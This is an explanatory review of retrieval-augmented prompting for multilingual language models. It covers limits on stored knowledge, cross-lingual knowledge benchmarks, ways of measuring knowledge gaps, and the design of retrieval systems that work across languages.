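# Retrieval-augmented prompting for cultural and professional knowledge in multilingual language models

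## What does it mean to supply knowledge through the prompt?

Retrieval-augmented prompting gives a language model information when someone asks it a question, rather than during training. A search program finds relevant text in an outside collection and adds it to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The model itself does not change. The technique is of particular interest for multilingual language models, which read and write many languages, because most of them were trained mainly on English and do worse in other languages.

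The search may return information, such as an encyclopedia passage on a festival or a clause from a hospital's rules. It may also return a worked example for the model to imitate, such as a sentence someone has already translated. Passages and examples make up for different shortfalls in what the model already has.

### What the weights hold

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn text into a prediction of the text that follows. Developers train it by adjusting the weights to improve its predictions on a very large body of writing. The weights come to store facts as well as grammar, because storing Dante's birthplace helps the model complete "the poet Dante was born in" with "Florence". Stored knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without any information added to the prompt.

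A model's weights can store only a limited amount of knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates the limit at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, drawing on earlier measurements such as the 3.6 bits for GPT-style models in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). If a university could have opened in any year from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 candidates, and picking one out takes about 9 bits (2 to the power of 9 is 512). A model can't work out the year from other facts, so its weights have to store those bits, which takes two to five parameters. Li asked models of known size some 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Across 93 models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of right answers rose with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models were no measurably better at recalling obscure facts than older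 models of the same size, although small models have become much better at reasoning.

Models best store the facts that their training text repeats. A few subjects fill a great many web pages, while most appear on very few. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review how models lose or distort facts in this "long tail". In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took a large set of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, was tested in English and got 25% right when about ten documents supported the answer and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

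Because that is a correlation, Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped markedly on questions that had lost many documents. On a second question set, people given the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not harder in themselves. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, the researchers estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts from its weights alone.

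A language model is especially likely to get a fact wrong if the fact appears only once in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on errors after the first round of training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should be expected to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. The proof rests on the fact that a model used to judge whether statements are true will misclassify some of them. Its rate of false output is at least about twice that misclassification rate, apart from small corrections. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a model has not learned the right date, the 364 wrong ones are just as plausible. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model of about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three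 dates, all wrong.

The strongest recent models can fail to recall even facts they have stored, so "stored badly" doesn't fully describe their failures. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts missing from a model's weights from facts that the weights hold but the question fails to bring out. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can produce it after reading the part of the Wikipedia article that leads up to it, and as known only if the model also answers four differently worded questions without that lead-in. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when they didn't reason first.

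Rarity reduced recall more than encoding. From the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages to the least visited, Gemini 3 Pro's encoding rate fell from 99.5% to 94.5%, while its recall of the facts it had encoded fell from 84.6% to 63.3%.

Someone thought these facts worth including in Wikipedia. Li's hardest questions include some about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name such a person's field and one real piece of evidence for it, such as a paper or a co-author. A local custom or a professional rule may well be closer to these scientists than to the Wikipedia facts in how obscure it is, especially if people have described it mainly in a low-resource language, one with little digital text for training or retrieval. Bengali, Tamil and Javanese each account for less than 0.1% of a standard web crawl, according to *Not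 All Languages Are Created Equal in LLMs* (Huang, Tang et al., 2023).

### One question, three prompts

Calderon and colleagues ask which well-known band gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. The answer is Oasis. A model given only the question has to rely on its stored knowledge. It may fail even if its weights hold the fact, because models can often recall a fact in only one direction. For example, a model can say where Oasis gave its first concert but be unable to say which band gave its first concert at the Boardwalk.

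Suppose a retriever, a program that ranks documents or examples by their relevance to a query, searches a corpus (a collection of documents) and finds a sentence stating that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. The program puts the sentence above the question, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. Searching an outside collection for relevant text and adding it to the prompt before the model answers is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It should help with both of the failures that Calderon and colleagues distinguish. If the weights lack the fact, the passage supplies it. If the weights contain the fact but the model can't recall it, related text may be enough to help it do so. The encoding test works the same way, since the lead-in from the article does not contain the answer.

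In the third version, the retriever searches a collection of solved questions. It might return "In what city was the poet Dante born?" with the answer "Florence" or, if the collection is good, a question about another band and another club. Each solved question is a demonstration, a worked example placed in the prompt for the model to imitate. In-context learning is performing a task from demonstrations without changing the model's weights. The Dante example shows that the answer should be a name rather than a paragraph, but it contains no information about Oasis.

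A demonstration can show a model the form of an answer, or the method for reaching it, without supplying a fact the model lacks. Kandpal and colleagues placed four solved questions before every test question, and BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts was still 25%. The distinction between demonstrations and passages is not perfectly sharp, though. In translation, a retrieved example may contain a term the new sentence needs, and it then also supplies knowledge as a passage would.

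Supplying a passage carries its own risks, because the retriever may miss the right one, the passage may be wrong, or the model may fail to use it. Kandpal and colleagues found that a relevant document made a model less dependent on frequent exposure to the fact in training, but that retrieval systems still did somewhat worse on facts with few documents. A subject that few people have written about is harder for a model to learn in training and also harder to retrieve.

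### The survey and its claim

The habit of treating passages and demonstrations as one method owes something to Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Large Language Model*, a survey released in April 2024. They sort the ways of improving a multilingual model by whether its weights change. What they call parameter-tuning alignment changes the weights, and it can happen at four stages:

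- pretraining, the first long training on raw text;
- supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses;
- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers steer the training;
- fine-tuning for one particular task, such as translation.

Parameter-frozen alignment leaves the weights alone and works through the prompt. Here too they name four methods:

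- direct prompting, which puts the request to the model as it stands;
- code-switching prompting, which mixes words from several languages in one utterance;
- translation alignment prompting, which has the request translated or restated in another language, usually English, on the way to an answer;
- retrieval augmented alignment, which adds material from an outside search.

For retrieval, the survey cites five works that fetch cultural or professional knowledge, ranging from a study of translation strategies to a RAG system for a company with a multicultural workforce. It cites nine more for demonstrations, though at least one of these, NoMIRACL, is a study of RAG, judging by its title. The survey concludes that retrieval "mitigates knowledge gaps". A knowledge gap is a shortfall in what a model answers correctly about one culture or field, or in one language, compared with another. The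 survey gives no figures at this point for the size of the gaps or how much of them retrieval removed.

Qin, Chen and colleagues published a revised version, *A survey of multilingual large language models*, in the journal *Patterns* in January 2025. It includes the same five and nine works. Its conclusion now includes the claim that retrieval "further mitigates knowledge gaps", and a new table lists scores for GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, on MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages.

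Two rows of that table represent retrieval, and both come from Huang and colleagues. One uses only their XLT (cross-lingual-thought prompting) template, which has six instructions in English, including one to restate the problem in English before solving it. The other adds five worked examples, which raised the model's average over ten languages from 68.6% to 71.3%. This is the table's only like-for-like comparison. The 2.7-point gain was uneven across languages, with Bengali rising from 56.8% to 64.4% and Telugu falling from 42.0% to 40.8%.

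The other row's average of 61.0% is hard to compare with the 57.8% for step-by-step prompting without examples, because the two figures come from different papers and Huang and colleagues obtained the 61.0% with a basic prompt, although the table labels it step-by-step. The row's languages are also out of order. The 69.2% printed under Bengali is Huang and colleagues' score for German; their score for Bengali is 62.4%. The row is therefore weak evidence for the "notable gains, especially in low-resource languages" that Qin and colleagues describe.

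A larger difficulty is that Huang and colleagues used no retriever. They picked their examples at random from a development set, a batch of problems kept separate from the test. For benchmarks without one, they translated examples from the English training set. The problems are also poorly suited to revealing a knowledge gap, because a school arithmetic problem generally states every fact needed to solve it.

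In the same experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo solved an average of 23.3% of the problems across eleven languages with a plain prompt, 63.0% with five examples, and 70.0% with the XLT instructions and no examples. Since the instructions alone helped more than the examples, the examples probably helped by showing the model how to approach the problems.

Neither version of the survey supports its statement about knowledge gaps with a measurement. The statement may still be true, but the evidence has to come from retrieval experiments, and those need questions whose answers depend on a fact the model lacks.

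### Two meanings of "alignment"

Qin and colleagues use "alignment" to mean cross-lingual alignment, which is bringing a model's behaviour in one language into line with its behaviour in another, so that if it can solve a problem in English, it can also solve it in Thai. Writers on AI safety usually mean value alignment, which is bringing a model's conduct and expressed values into line with what people want. Kalai and colleagues use the word in roughly this way when they imagine an "aligned model" that admits uncertainty and never invents an answer.

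The two senses share some tools, which adds to the confusion. Developers commonly use RLHF to make a model more helpful or less harmful, but the survey describes it as a way to align languages, because developers can gather people's preferences in many languages at once. The survey lists safety separately, among the open problems.

The survey's phrase for the examples that a retriever fetches, "alignment demonstrations", is therefore ambiguous to readers from AI safety. A solved arithmetic problem in Thai, placed before a new one, serves cross-lingual alignment, while a polite refusal in Thai to help with a fraud serves value alignment. The same retriever could fetch either. Success means right answers in the first case and acceptable conduct in the second, so evidence that retrieval achieves one doesn't show that it achieves the other.

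The two aims can conflict. A model that gives the same advice about table manners in Thai as in English is consistent across languages, but it may be giving Thai users advice that suits Americans. Qin and colleagues list a version of this conflict among their unsolved problems, asking how to keep universal knowledge consistent without losing what is particular to each language and culture.

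## What knowledge gaps do these models have, and how is closing one measured?

On general exam questions, the best models now do almost as well in other languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists scores on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%. Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a 95 in English and a 94 in Hindi on its page *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language*.

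Global-MMLU scores are weak evidence about local knowledge. The benchmark extends an English-language exam to other languages, so a model can do well on it in Yoruba while knowing very little about Nigeria. Finding gaps in local knowledge requires questions about local subjects.

### Three kinds of gap

A model may get a local question wrong because it never learned the fact, which is common for subjects few people have written about. The clearest cases are questions about events after the model's training data ends. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test from such events, keeping for each model only the questions it got wrong in both English and the other language when given no text to consult.

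The model may instead have learned the fact but be able to state it in only one language. Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German, which is well known in Germany. A model that learned this from German text may answer correctly in German but wrongly in Korean.

A model's knowledge can also differ between cultures that share a language. A model may write excellent Spanish and still have much less knowledge of Bolivia than of Spain. Translating the question doesn't help, because the gap is in the model's knowledge of Bolivia.

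To tell these gaps apart, a benchmark has to vary the language of a question separately from the culture it is about, because a single wrong answer doesn't show which gap caused it.

### The same country in seven languages

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tests models' knowledge of nine countries with a benchmark called XNationQA. It covers 1,760 wars, national leaders, national parks and UNESCO world heritage sites in China, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Spain, the UK and the US. Each question asks for a year or a place and offers one right and three wrong options. Each item has four wordings in each of seven languages, for a total of 49,280 questions.

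The eight models were often more accurate about a country in English than in the country's main language. Averaged over all nine countries, GPT-4 located 97% of national parks correctly in English, 75% in Japanese and 60% in Chinese. The weakness was more in the languages than in knowledge of the countries, since models often did better on China, India and Japan than on Germany or Spain, even though they did badly in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese.

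Tanwar and colleagues also measured how much of a model's knowledge was available in all seven languages. They counted an item as correct in a language if the model got at least three of the four wordings right. Of the national parks that Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, got right in at least one language, it got only 8% right in all seven. These models are now old, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

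The evidence is mixed on whether models generally answer local questions better in English. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers of 31 languages write 500 questions per language on locally relevant topics, and commissioned English translations. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.1 points higher in the local language than in English, while the chat version of Mixtral 8x22B scored 5.4 points lower. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about Spanish-speaking Latin America, and all nine scored higher in Spanish than in English, by 0.7 to 4.7 points.

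The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement, because a model is likely to do best in the language with the most text about the subject. Tanwar and colleagues took their lists from English Wikipedia, so English text about each item exists. Hupkes and Bogoychev started from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language, and Karmim and colleagues started from categories such as "Cultura de Chile".

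### Facts learned in one language

XNationQA covers famous things, which may appear in a model's training data in several languages, so a right answer in Hindi doesn't show that the model transferred the fact from English. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses facts that probably appeared in the training data in only one language. It draws 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, and translates each question into all 12.

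The main score, overall success, is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly both in the article's language and in the language being tested. A second score, transfer, counts only the questions the model answered correctly in the article's language, so it measures failures to transfer knowledge separately from failures to produce it at all. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success of eight models, at 41.6%. Its transfer score was 65.0%, meaning it failed to transfer about a third of the facts it could state in the article's language.

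Newer models still have this problem. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on the ECLeKTic questions. Qwen3-235B answered 28.3% correctly and GPT-OSS-120B 20.6%. After controlling for question difficulty and how well each model reads each language, the researchers found that accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the source and question languages shared a script. Beyond that, sharing a language family, or even being the same language, made no significant difference.

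Some of the missing facts are stored in the model's weights, but the model fails to recall them. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out which language a fact probably came from, answer in that language, and then translate the answer back. In one example, they asked a model in Italian where the Argentine scholar Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. The model named the University of Buenos Aires when it worked through English, but correctly named the National University of La Plata when it worked through Spanish.

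This method raised accuracy on ECLeKTic from 38.4% to 53.1%, while reasoning in the language of the question reached 44.6%. Making thirteen attempts and selecting among the answers reached 59.3%. None of these approaches used outside text, so retrieval is not the only way to narrow this gap. Neither Diskind and colleagues nor Bandarkar and colleagues tested the leading models of late 2026, and better recall may have narrowed the gap further since their studies.

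ECLeKTic assumes that a missing Wikipedia article means the model saw little about the subject in that language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) avoids this assumption by removing all Persian text about certain people and things from the training data. The model then learned facts about them in English. Its transfer score in Persian was 39.9%, against a floor of 26.0% for a model with no transfer, so some knowledge crossed from English to Persian but most did not.

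*LiveCLKTBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It trains models on new documents in one language and tests them in others. Transfer depended strongly on how distant the two languages were, and it was often better in one direction than the other. Larger models transferred more, but further increases in size helped less.

### Spain and Latin America in Spanish

Karmim and colleagues wanted to compare cultures while keeping the language constant. Existing tests were of limited use because only 1.6% of the culturally relevant content in Global-MMLU concerns Latin America. They built LatamQA, a set of 23,499 multiple-choice questions on 20 Latin American countries, and used a similar process to write questions about Spain. One question asks which Mexican state the *memela*, a traditional dish, comes from (Puebla).

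All nine models did better on Spain than on Spanish-speaking Latin America, with both sets of questions in Spanish. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Latin America | Spain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8% | 79.1% | 10.3 points |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 71.6% | 81.0% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.5% | 88.0% | 6.5 points |
| PatagonIA | 82.0% | 86.9% | 4.9 points |
| Mistral-large | 85.4% | 87.6% | 2.2 points |

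PatagonIA specialises in Chilean Spanish, yet it did better on the questions about Spain. Those questions may have been somewhat easier, because nobody matched the two sets for difficulty. But every model did better on Spain, and in BLEnD, an earlier benchmark of everyday knowledge, models also did better on Spain than on Mexico.

A model may also know the right answer for each country but answer for the wrong one. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", without naming a place, and collected the correct answers for 49 countries or regions. In the 11 languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses, although it would match a correct local answer 26% of the time. Models often gave the right local answer and added the American one.

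Among Spanish-speaking countries, the models favoured Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua. More knowledge about Honduras might not fix this, because the model or the retriever would also need some indication that the user is in Honduras.

### Measuring whether a gap has closed

Suppose a model's accuracy is A0 without retrieval and A1 with it, both written as fractions of 1. Two measures describe the improvement:

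- gain = A1 − A0
- error reduction = (A1 − A0) / (1 − A0)

Error reduction is the share of the model's former errors that retrieval removes. In ECLeKTic, Goldman and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia passage in the prompt, and the overall success of Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. The gain was 59.8 points out of a possible 65.5, an error reduction of about 91%. This is close to the best that retrieval could do on these questions, because the researchers supplied the right passage themselves instead of relying on a retriever to find it.

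To see whether a gap between languages has closed, researchers have to compute it before and after retrieval, because neither measure shows this. The figures below are invented.

| | Before retrieval | After retrieval | Gain | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 88% | 8 points | 40% |
| Hausa | 40% | 46% | 6 points | 10% |
| Gap | 40 points | 42 points | | |

Scores improve in both languages, but the gap between them widens from 40 to 42 points. Reporting only the Hausa result would show that retrieval helped Hausa speakers but hide their wider gap with English speakers. The gap narrows only if the lower-scoring language gains more points than the other.

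Whether a gap appears to close can depend on the measure. In the same example, the Hausa score rises from 50% to 52% of the English score, so a ratio like the one on Anthropic's page would show Hausa catching up. Error reduction can make Hausa appear to fall behind even when the gap in scores narrows. If the Hausa score itself had risen to 52%, the gap would have shrunk to 36 points, but the error reduction in Hausa would still be only 20%, half that in English.

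A gap between languages needs to be read alongside the model's average score, because a model that does poorly in every language can also have a small gap. Hupkes and Bogoychev define the gap as the difference between a model's scores in its best and worst languages. The chat version of Qwen2.5 72B had the smallest gap of the 11 models they tested, at 8 points, but its average score was 2.5%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had a gap of 34.8 points and an average of 34.4%.

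Even when retrieval supplies a missing fact, a model may use it better in one language than in another. Ki and colleagues gave models a document containing a new fact in one language and an English document without it. The closed models answered about equally well in either language, but three small open-weight models scored 12 to 18 points higher when the question was in the same language as the document with the answer. Testing these models only in that language would overstate how much the document helps people who ask in other languages.

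### How scoring changes the result

Multiple-choice scores overstate what a model knows because it can guess. With four options, a model that knows nothing should get about 25%, and Bloomz, a multilingual model that Tanwar and colleagues tested, got 24% on questions about leaders' birth years. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A model that knows 40% of the answers in Hausa and 80% in English would therefore be expected to score 55% in Hausa and 85% in English.

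Guessing therefore makes the Hausa score look much better and shrinks the gap from 40 points to 30. It also shrinks gains by a quarter. Error reduction doesn't change, because guessing shrinks the gain and the remaining errors in the same proportion.

Multiple-choice options also give the model help that a person asking a real question wouldn't provide. The model may recognise a name it couldn't have produced, or rule out options that look wrong. In LatamQA, one language model wrote both the questions and the wrong options, and those options may not mislead other models.

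Open questions avoid these problems, but someone has to decide which answers are correct. Exact matching accepts an answer only if it is identical to one on a list, usually after removing capitals and punctuation. If the list contains only "4", the answer "four" is marked wrong. Names are harder to match because they have abbreviations, alternative forms and different spellings when written in another script. The prompt that generated the questions in *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) therefore asks for every correct variant of each answer.

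Exact-match scoring can also show a gap that doesn't reflect a difference in knowledge. In MultiLoKo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 24 points higher on local questions in the local language than in English, while no other model showed a difference above 6.4 points. Hupkes and Bogoychev note that chat models often ignored the required answer format, especially in English, so much of that difference probably comes from formatting. Retrieval could similarly raise scores without adding knowledge if a passage leads a model to copy the expected spelling of an answer it already knew.

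Many researchers now use another language model to judge whether an answer means the same as the correct one. Goldman and colleagues also give the judge the relevant passage. Judges make mistakes. Mor-Lan and colleagues checked 80 judgements by hand and agreed with 92% of them. Such errors matter most when a judge is less reliable in one language than in another, because the difference then looks like a knowledge gap.

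## How does retrieval work when question and documents are in different languages?

When Goldman and colleagues tested retrieval on ECLeKTic, they supplied the right passage themselves. A working system has to find the passage among millions, and the best one may not be in the language of the question. This makes the search more likely to miss the passage, and even if the search finds it, the model is more likely to misinterpret it. The model may also answer in a language the user can't read.

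### One question, step by step

In *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task*, Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2026) asked Llama-3-8B in Korean who made the song "Barbie Girl". The answer is Aqua, a Danish-Norwegian pop group. Without retrieval, the model named three other people.

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits its documents into short passages, because a whole article covers many subjects and takes up a lot of the prompt. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, split Wikipedia into 100-word passages and put the article's title at the top of each one, so that a passage beginning "It was released in May 1997" still shows which song it describes. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so passages in these languages are 100 characters long instead. A Thai passage therefore holds much less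 than an English one, only about 20 to 25 words.

An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Developers train multilingual embedding models to do this across languages, so that a Korean sentence has an embedding close to that of its English translation. The system stores the embeddings of all its passages and, when the Korean question arrives, computes an embedding for the question too.

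The usual way to compare the question with a passage is cosine similarity. If q and d are their embeddings, each with n numbers, then

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (|q| × |d|)

where |q| is the length of q, the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ². The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question has the embedding (1, 2, 2), an English passage about the song has (2, 2, 1) and a Korean passage about a Barbie film has (2, −1, 2). All three have length 3. The English passage scores (2 + 4 + 2)/9 = 0.89 and the film scores (2 − 2 + 4)/9 = 0.44, so the English passage ranks higher although it shares no words with the question. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

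Some systems add a keyword score. The standard one, BM25, gives a passage points for each question word it contains, with more points for rare words and an adjustment for long passages. It is good at finding exact names. But "Barbie" in Korean script doesn't match "Barbie" in English, so keyword scoring mostly finds passages in the question's language. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, combined BM25 with two embedding-based retrievers by rescaling each score to a 0–1 range and averaging the results.

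Comparing embeddings is fast but rough, because the system computes each passage's embedding before it receives the question. Many systems therefore fetch more passages than they need and pass them to a reranker, a second model that processes the question and each passage together and scores the match again. Wang and colleagues fetched 50 passages and kept the best five. Ranaldi and colleagues also cut 50 passages to five, but did so by comparing embeddings again.

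The program now assembles the prompt. Ranaldi and colleagues' template starts with an instruction to answer from the reference evidence, followed by the five passages and then the question. They also told the model which language to answer in.

For "Barbie Girl", three of the five passages were in Korean and two in English. One of the English passages named Aqua. The Korean ones covered a 2005 music video and two Barbie films, one of them with seven original songs. The search had found the answer, but Llama-3-8B didn't use it and replied in Korean that Mozart had composed the songs with modern pop producers. GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, answered correctly from the mixed passages. Llama-3-8B also answered correctly once the researchers had translated the passages into English.

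### What should the system translate?

Ranaldi and colleagues compared three designs for handling questions in many languages:

- translate the question into English and search only English Wikipedia;
- leave the question as it is and search Wikipedia in all the test's languages at once;
- search all the languages, then translate the retrieved passages into English before the model answers.

They also tried searching only the Wikipedia edition in the question's language. The table gives GPT-4o's average character 3-gram recall on three sets of factual questions. This is the share of three-character sequences in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer.

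| Design | MKQA | MLQA | XOR-TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 38.3 | 41.2 | 29.8 |
| Translate the question | 50.2 | 50.4 | 38.6 |
| Search the question's language only | 49.5 | 50.4 | 39.7 |
| Search all languages | 55.7 | 55.9 | 42.1 |
| Search all, translate the passages | 58.0 | 58.6 | 44.7 |

Translating the question is risky because a question is short, so one wrong word can make the search return irrelevant passages. For example, one Spanish question was who wrote variations on "Campanita del lugar", a Spanish version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" (the answer is Mozart). Google Translate turned the title into "Tinkerbell of the Place", and the search returned passages about Peter Pan and "Jingle Bells". Mistranslating a retrieved passage does less harm because the search is already done and the model has four other passages.

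Searching only documents in the question's language fails for a different reason. Many Wikipedias are small. The collection that Ranaldi and colleagues used has 41.5 million passages in English but 124,000 in Telugu. Even large Wikipedias lack some information. When asked in Chinese how many queens England has had, Llama-3-8B answered four, including a "Margaret I". Chinese Wikipedia didn't have the information, but an English passage gave the expected answer, eight.

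Translating passages into English seems to help because models read English best, rather than because a common language helps in itself. GPT-4o did worse when the passages were translated into a language closer to the question's than when they were translated into English. On Korean questions, it scored 49.6 with passages in English and 42.9 with passages in Japanese, only slightly above the 41.3 it scored with no translation.

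The best design narrowed the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages on two of the three question sets. With GPT-4o, the gap fell from 25.2 to 18.7 points on MKQA and from 7.8 to 3.3 on XOR-TyDi QA, but stayed at about 20 points on MLQA. Part of the remaining gap may come from the measure, which scores answers by matching three-character sequences. "Aqua" contains two such sequences, but its Korean spelling is only three characters long, so one wrong character reduces the score to zero.

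MKQA also favours English sources, because it consists of questions that English speakers typed into Google, translated into other languages. In *XRAG*, Liu, Trenous and colleagues (2025) instead used questions that people in Germany, Japan and Spain had asked chatbots in their own languages. They searched Google for each question twice, once as written and once in English translation, and had a language model judge whether the results contained enough for a good answer. The model had to account for where the user lived, so a tax question from Germany needed German tax rules.

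| Results used | Germany | Japan | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's language | 59.8% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| In English | 56.3% | 44.3% | 48.4% |
| Both together | 71.5% | 68.3% | 68.9% |

Some of the improvement from combining the two may come from giving the model more text. But own-language results alone still did better than English results alone in all three countries, so a system that searches only in English performs considerably worse than it could.

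The ranking of these designs can change. In *CORAL*, Lee, Song and Kang (2026) tested them on 1,345 multiple-choice questions about Korean culture from the CLIcK benchmark, using a model with only 3 billion parameters to answer. Translating the question and searching in English, one of the weaker designs for Ranaldi and colleagues, came first with 56.1%. Searching all languages and translating the passages gave 53.8%, searching only Korean gave 53.5%, and searching all languages without translation gave 50.8%. The small model may have been much better at English than Korean, in which case the best design depends on the model as well as the question.

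### Reading a passage in another language

The translation results suggest that models have trouble reading in one language to answer in another. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this directly, without a search step, in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*. They gave more than 40 models passages containing the answers and asked the same 1,190 questions in 12 languages. In the cross-language test, the passage was in English, the question was in another language, and the model had to copy the answer in English. The scores below are F1, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one.

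| Model | All in English | English passage, other question | All in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before post-training | 76.0 | 49.0 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 77.9 | 72.1 | 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, after | 81.8 | 76.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, after | 77.1 | 66.0 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 78.8 | 75.7 |

Post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, raised the small Llama model's cross-language score by 23 points and its English score by only two. Model size mattered much less, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse across languages than the Qwen model a tenth its size. Gao and colleagues suspect that the larger models had too little post-training in languages other than English.

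After post-training, the small models did better with an English passage than with one in the question's own language, which is consistent with the advantage of translating passages into English. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the model also answered in English, while a real user asking in Korean wants an answer in Korean.

Gao and colleagues also estimated how often a model had located the right sentence, regardless of what it then wrote. They altered parts of the passage and checked which sentence affected the output most. For the post-trained small Llama model, this was the sentence with the answer 94% of the time in English and 87% in the other languages. The model was therefore finding the right sentence more often than its answers suggested. Their analysis of its layers supports this. The early layers turn the question into a largely language-independent form and the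 later ones pick out the answer, with the weak point in the last layers.

Combining passages in two languages is harder. For XRAG, a benchmark from Amazon, Liu and colleagues wrote questions that require two news articles to answer, such as whether the United States or Germany won its first gold medal earlier at the 2024 Olympics. In one version of the test, the model receives one of these articles in English, the other in the user's language, and six related but unhelpful articles. GPT-4o answered 57.6% of questions correctly on average across German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, compared with 61.6% when everything was in English.

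To find the cause of the difference, the researchers switched one part at a time to English. Putting the question, and therefore the answer, in English raised the score by less than a point. Also translating the two useful articles raised it to 61.2%, which removed nearly all of the difference. GPT-4o's main difficulty was therefore reasoning over articles in two languages, since it wrote answers in other languages almost as well as in English.

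### Failures peculiar to many languages

Retrieving documents in a low-resource language can be worse than not retrieving any. Lee and colleagues tested this on BLEnD, using multiple-choice questions in English about everyday life in 16 countries. When they searched only the Wikipedia in the local language, such as Sundanese for West Java, accuracy for low-resource languages fell from 55.7% without retrieval to 51.9%. Accuracy for high-resource languages fell by about half as much. The search may have matched English questions poorly to passages in the local language, or the small Wikipedias may not have contained the answers. Either way, the retriever adds its five nearest passages to the prompt, however weak the match.

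Rerankers tend to favour certain languages. Wang and colleagues searched Wikipedia in 13 languages and found that most of the five passages a common reranker kept were in English or the question's language. They give the share as more than 70% in one part of the paper and around 60% in another. Passages in those languages may really be the most useful, so the researchers tested this by splitting the 50 candidates by language, having the model answer from each language's passages separately, and keeping the best answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6, and the best answers came from passages in many different languages.

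These figures probably exaggerate the harm. The researchers chose the best of up to 13 answers by comparing them with the correct one, so some of the gain is luck. They also split the credit among languages that tied for best, which makes the useful passages look more spread out. The gain was 21 points in Arabic and nine in English, but English started closer to a perfect score, and the gain closed about 31% of the gap in both languages. The reranker's scores correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with the quality of the resulting answers, which is stronger evidence of a problem.

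The model that generates the answer also favors some languages over others. In *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, Park and Lee (2025) gave a model the same passages, had it answer in eight languages, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. They treated the language whose answers agreed most with the others as the preferred one, though answers that agree can all be wrong.

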